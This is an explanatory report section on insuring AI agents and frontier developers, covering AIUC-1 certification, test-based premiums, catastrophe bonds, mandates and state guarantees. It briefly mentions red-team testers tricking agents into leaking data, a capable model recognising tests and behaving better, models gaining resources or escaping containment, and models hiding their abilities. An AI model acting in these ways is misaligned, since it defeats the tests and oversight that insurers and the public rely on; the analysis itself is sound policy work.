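The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, launched publicly in July 2025. It combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor checks the applicant's policies and safeguards, and testers try to make the agent fail, for example by tricking it into revealing confidential data. Certification lasts a year, with repeat tests at least every three months. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained insurance this way in early 2026 after thousands of simulated attacks.

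The insurance covers losses when an agent fails, for example by giving false information or leaking data. The payout depends on the damage and the policy's terms, not on how far a score has fallen. This makes the cover broader than a performance guarantee but leaves more to dispute after a loss. AIUC's business is based on the idea that safer agents should get better terms, but it does not appear to publish a price list, so outsiders cannot tell how much a good test result saves.

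AIUC also has some of the same conflict of interest as independent verification organisations, because it needs companies to want its certificate. The conflict is weaker if AIUC loses money when certified agents fail, which depends on how it splits claims with the insurers behind its policies.

AIUC-1 tests the finished agent, which a company has usually built on somebody else's model. Like the US government's tests of finished models, it does not show how closely the model's developer supervised the training.

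### Prices based on tests instead of claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this cannot work for frontier AI, because the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, so last year's claims involve much weaker agents. They propose setting prices from test results instead, much like a cyber insurer hiring people to attack a customer's network before setting a price.

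The calculation starts with a failure rate. If an agent will handle *n* requests a year, fails on a share *f* of them, and each failure costs *a* on average, the expected loss is

*n* × *f* × *a*.

Suppose an agent handles a million requests a year, and in a test of 10,000 requests it wrongly grants 20 refunds of $50 each. The failure rate is 0.2%, so the insurer expects 2,000 wrong refunds a year and a loss of $100,000. If claims make up 70% of the premium, the customer pays about $143,000. A fix that reduces the failures to five in 10,000 would lower the premium to about $36,000. The customer would know the saving in advance and could compare it with the cost of the fix.

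Even here the estimate is rough. With 20 failures in the test, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12 to 31 per 10,000, which puts the expected loss between about $60,000 and $155,000. More tests would narrow the range but would not show whether real customers behave like simulated ones. The insurer can learn that only by comparing its forecasts with actual claims, so it still needs claims data, though less than it would without the tests.

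The method doesn't work for disasters because nobody knows what counts as one trial. An insurer would need about 500 trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.6%, the figure for a careful developer in the worked example. But that figure is the chance that a model causes a disaster over its whole period of use, so each trial would have to be an entire model, and no developer will ever train 500 comparable frontier models. Running 500 dangerous prompts is much easier, but it doesn't measure that chance, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

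Training records could help fill this gap, because they show how the model came to behave well in the tests. But there appears to be no public example of an underwriter asking how a frontier model was supervised in training. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about a system's safeguards and the customer's knowledge and governance of AI, and require performance tests and simulated attacks. Their main recommendations do not include checking the developer's training environments or its response to alarms. This is reasonable for a policy sold to a hospital or a software company, which could not answer such questions, but an insurer covering the developer itself could ask for the records.

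### What frontier developers have

The best-known figure for a frontier developer's insurance comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks with the help of the insurance broker Aon. Dey (2025), summarising the report for Reuters, notes that another source disputed the figure and put it much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in multibillion-dollar lawsuits. The figure is more than a year old, and OpenAI may have changed its cover since.

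Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the newspaper that insurers lacked enough capacity to cover model providers. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, possibly through a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. It had roughly $60 billion of investor funds to draw on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is 200 times the disputed limit. A captive can keep money available for victims, but no outside insurer has a reason to inspect the developer's training unless the captive passes on some of the risk.

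The lawsuits behind these discussions were largely about copyright. An insurer worried about such claims would ask where a developer got its training data before asking how closely anyone oversaw the model. So even a much larger market for developers' insurance might do little at first to encourage oversight.

Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October for its planned share sale, that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). The insurance industry as a whole may lack both the expertise and the capacity to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurers can add capacity by sharing a risk among many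 companies, but that does not supply the missing expertise.

The warning is consistent with what Kalinich said a year earlier, but it does not prove that insurers refused Anthropic more cover, because companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without a maximum. If customers' own insurers exclude AI, customers have more reason to demand such promises, which shift more of the risk to the developer.

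### What a discount could be worth

Suppose the developer in the worked example bought a policy with a $300 million limit. A disaster would do $100 billion of harm, so the insurer would have to pay the full limit. Its expected payment would be $3 million without oversight, when the chance of a disaster is 1.0%, and $1.8 million with oversight, when the chance is 0.6%. A discount that exactly matched this difference would save the developer $1.2 million, less than 1% of the $150 million that oversight costs.

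The discount hardly changes the shortfall, because most of it replaces money that the developer would have saved anyway:

| Effect of the $300 million policy | Developer's saving from oversight, $ million | Shortfall, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Policy with the same price for everyone | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| Perfect discount, and the policy pays part of the $20 billion | 80.0 | 70.0 |
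| Perfect discount, and the policy pays on top of the $20 billion | 81.2 | 68.8 |

If the insurer charges every developer the same price, the policy slightly weakens the incentive for oversight, because the developer no longer bears the first $300 million of damages. The policy strengthens that incentive only if it increases the amount victims can collect and the insurer prices each developer's risk accurately.

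If oversight also lowers the chance of a smaller incident, such as a $50 million break-in, from 10% to 6%, as in the earlier example of punitive damages, an insurer that priced the risk accurately would take another $2 million off the premium. A policy limit of $5 billion would raise the discount for disaster risk to $20 million. That discount alone would pay for the oversight only if the limit were at least $37.5 billion, 125 times the figure attributed to OpenAI.

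A low limit also makes inspection unprofitable for the insurer. With a $300 million limit, even a careless developer would pay a premium of only about $4.3 million for the disaster risk, less than the $5 million cost of inspecting its training.

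## Insuring catastrophic AI losses

A frontier developer has little reason to buy insurance against damages it could never pay, and few insurers want to sell it. Several researchers therefore want governments to make this insurance mandatory or back it financially. That would give victims more money to claim, but it would encourage oversight only if careless developers paid higher premiums or could not get insurance.

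### When insurance reduces harm

According to Trout, insurance has two opposing effects. It adds moral hazard, which grows with the policy limit, but it also gives the insurer a reason to prevent losses by inspecting the company, setting conditions, adjusting the premium, funding safety research or lobbying for stricter rules. Insurance reduces harm when these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. This can happen only if something already makes the company less careful than it should be and does not affect the insurer in the same way.

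Trout finds several such distortions in frontier AI besides competition and the spread of safety research to rivals. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, but each company would rather let the others pay to prevent it. Many developers are young companies with optimistic founders, and the fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout acknowledges that fair premiums alone would not correct the incentive to be first to market, because a developer would face the same trade-off as before. The insurer would also have to require minimum precautions.

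Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Outsiders can't pressure a company by refusing to buy its product, as customers can. Companies also learn from small, frequent accidents, but a manager may never see a rare one. Insurers try harder when a single claim could ruin them, because they can't wait to learn the right price from claims. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

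Studies of pollution insurance broadly fit this pattern. Trout cites research in which insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made the pollution worse, while insurance for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. But insurers can't yet inspect AI oversight and recognize when it is sound, as they can with a storage tank.

Trout also expects more effort from specialised insurers with a few large customers and little competition. Clear, strict liability helps too, because otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent accidents. Insurers do worst with risks they have not thought of. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

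### Two ways to require insurance

Trout compares a poorly designed insurance mandate with a better one:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must buy insurance** | Many developers and companies that deploy their models | A few frontier developers |
| **Harms** | A wide variety, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| **Minimum cover** | About $100 million | At least $2 billion |
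| **Exclusions** | Insurers may add many | None for harms such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| **Eligible insurers** | Almost any, including a developer's own captive | Financially strong insurers, but no captive that serves only its owner |

Trout expects that under the broad mandate, insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and compete for the remaining business without studying it closely. The largest developers would use captives, which have little power to restrain the companies that own them. The narrow mandate would force an insurer to study the worst risks, but insurers might not be willing to cover them. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage well above $500 million.

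Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If developers refused, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, probably at higher prices.

Weil also favours compulsory insurance, with yearly policies that cover a developer's whole operations. A new frontier training run would trigger a fresh assessment, and the insurer could then ask how the developer planned to supervise the run. Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

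If premiums matched expected claims in the worked example, oversight would lower the premium on a $2 billion policy by 0.4% of the limit, or $8 million, which is less than oversight costs. If insurance took over all of the developer's liability, a discount set this way would pay for oversight only once the limit reached the $37.5 billion calculated earlier. If the developer still had $20 billion of its own at stake, it would need another $17.5 billion of cover.

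Existing insurance capacity is far smaller. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in September 2026. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies in any industry have no more than $20 billion of cover across all their policies.

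High prices would strengthen the incentive. At 6% to 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million. If oversight reduced the whole premium by 40%, matching the reduction in risk, it would save $48 million to $80 million. The developer would save another $72 million on the $18 billion of damages that it would still have to pay itself, so oversight would be worth buying only if the premium were near the top of its range. But much of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty, which oversight might not reduce by 40%.

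If the law required insurance for frontier training, an insurer could also stop careless developers from training by refusing to cover them. That would give a private company much of the power of a licensing agency. Trout warns that under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might use its influence to keep the industry's standards low, since its customers would then be liable less often.

### Nuclear power as a precedent

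In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance and limited their liability. The money for an accident now comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | About $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators, after an accident at any plant | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
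| Above these | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion. The total here is higher because it is based on the maximum charge set by a 2023 inflation adjustment and on about 95 reactors.

The operator that has the accident pays no more per reactor into the second layer than any other operator, so the shared payment gives operators a stronger reason to watch each other than to be careful themselves. Weil proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers. Suppose five developers like the one in the worked example each had to pay up to $20 billion after a disaster at any of them. Victims could then collect the full $100 billion. If one developer spent $150 million on oversight, it would still save itself only $80 million, but it would save the other four a total of $320 million. Each developer would therefore want a rule that forced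 all five to do the oversight, since each one's $150 million would save the group $400 million.

A mutual can enforce such a rule. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives the example of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the nuclear industry's mutual, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers harm to outsiders, inspects plants separately and charges more for those its engineers rate poorly.

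NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, which weakens the comparison with AI. A meltdown destroys an expensive reactor, so the owners already have a strong reason to prevent one. An AI disaster could do enormous harm to outsiders while leaving the developer's data centres intact.

American nuclear plants have become safer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that critical safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives insurers much of the credit. But government regulators also became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and there are no similar uninsured plants to compare against. The evidence that insurers understood the risk is somewhat better. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating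 a reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data fit the insurers' estimate better. This may have been partly luck, since insurers usually charge extra when they are uncertain, which raises the risk implied by their premiums.

The liability limit also subsidises operators, but estimates of the subsidy vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a kind of accident that has never happened in the United States. The government used to sell operators its own guarantee for a fee based on a plant's maximum power. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that an operator could lower that fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running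 it more carefully. The government later phased out this guarantee in favour of the shared payments.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers lack. Buyers of a catastrophe bond earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a version for AI. A developer would issue the bond through a separate company, which would hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the interest, and if a disaster triggered the bond, the investors' money would go towards the damage.

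The interest would include a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety practices that does not exist yet. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want four to six times that amount on top. The developer would then pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, they could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

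In the worked example, the expected loss would be 1.0% without oversight and 0.6% with it. If investors charged the same five to seven times the expected loss, oversight would cut interest from 5–7% to 3–4.2%. With the proposed initial market split equally among five developers, each would save only about $2 million by adopting oversight. For the interest saving to cover the $70 million shortfall, one developer would need to issue $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion of bonds, which could be most of the larger market. That is much less than the $17.5 billion of extra cover it would need at fair prices, because the investors' markup also multiplies the saving from oversight. But even with oversight, the developer would pay $105 million in interest, so few developers would issue that many bonds unless the law required it.

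The trigger for a payout is hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not correspond to serious harm. It could also penalise developers that monitor their models closely, because they would detect more such events. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid disputes over which company was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to prevent losses. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after a measured event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

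These bonds are also hard to scale. Each dollar of cover requires a dollar of investors' money, which makes them expensive. Trout and colleagues say the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. An AI disaster would probably also lower the price of AI shares, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time. Investors know much less about a model than its developer does, so the bonds would still depend on good audits.

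### State guarantees

CSIS proposes a federal guarantee modelled on Price-Anderson. It follows a plan it attributes to Trout and colleagues, in which each developer would cover roughly the first $500 million privately, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. CSIS would prepare the guarantee now but wait for data on AI incidents and gaps in insurance cover before setting its terms. The law would also have to define which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Unclear wording can lead to costly disputes. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a $1.4 billion claim from a 2017 cyberattack.

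CSIS argues that if private insurance turns out to be sufficient, the guarantee would never pay out and would cost nothing. That overlooks its effect on care before any disaster. (Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813, also sponsored the CSIS research.) The effect in the worked example depends on where the guarantee starts and how the government charges for it:

| What the government pays for | Developer's saving from oversight, $ million | Gain from adopting oversight, $ million |
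|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | −70 |
| Losses above $500 million, free or for a flat fee | 2 | −148 |
| Losses above $20 billion, free or for a flat fee | 80 | −70 |
| Losses above $20 billion, for a fee that matches the risk | 400 | 250 |

A free guarantee weakens the developer's incentive to adopt oversight most when it covers losses that the developer could have paid. Covering losses above $20 billion helps victims without weakening that incentive, because the developer could not have paid them. A fee that matched the risk would work like the tax on risk and lead the developer to adopt oversight.

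The industry fund needs risk-based charges too. If five developers contributed equally to a $20 billion fund, and the law capped their liability as Price-Anderson does, a developer that caused a disaster would pay $500 million plus its $4 billion share. Oversight would save it only $18 million, compared with $80 million without the scheme.

Governments have a poor record of charging for the risks they insure. The US terrorism insurance programme, which began in 2002, collects nothing in advance and recovers some of its costs later through flat charges. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

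Trout proposes setting the fee for each training run with the help of a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If experts expected 10% of their colleagues to call a disaster likely and 30% did, those who called it likely would earn a bonus. Respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest and have nothing else to gain by lying. Developers have something else to gain, so Trout would have independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents and might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

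The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but their answers can still be wrong. Trout also suggests basing the fee on the computing used for training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one.

The fees would help fund safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. The square root of a project's total funding would equal the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. This would encourage developers to share the cost of research they could all use, although they could cheat by secretly funding each other's projects.

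### Losses that no fund could pay

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. If a model had a 0.1% chance of causing such a loss, the expected harm would be $16 billion. An insurer with a $37.5 billion limit would expect to pay only $37.5 million, so its premium would leave out more than 99% of the expected harm. Weil concedes that for losses this large, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and would therefore keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

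A government fee, like the tax on risk, can cover harm beyond the policy limit because the developer pays it in advance. Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe, one that killed everyone or permanently ruined humanity's future. For that risk, the fee would serve only as a tax to discourage dangerous development, and a $16 billion charge could stop a project.

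Weil argues that ordinary insurance would still help, because many precautions prevent both insurable and uninsurable harm. Better containment, for example, could have prevented OpenAI's July 2026 break-ins and might also stop a more capable model from escaping. An insurer would have less reason to pay for precautions that matter only in the worst cases, such as looking for signs that a model is hiding its abilities, unless hiding them also caused smaller losses.
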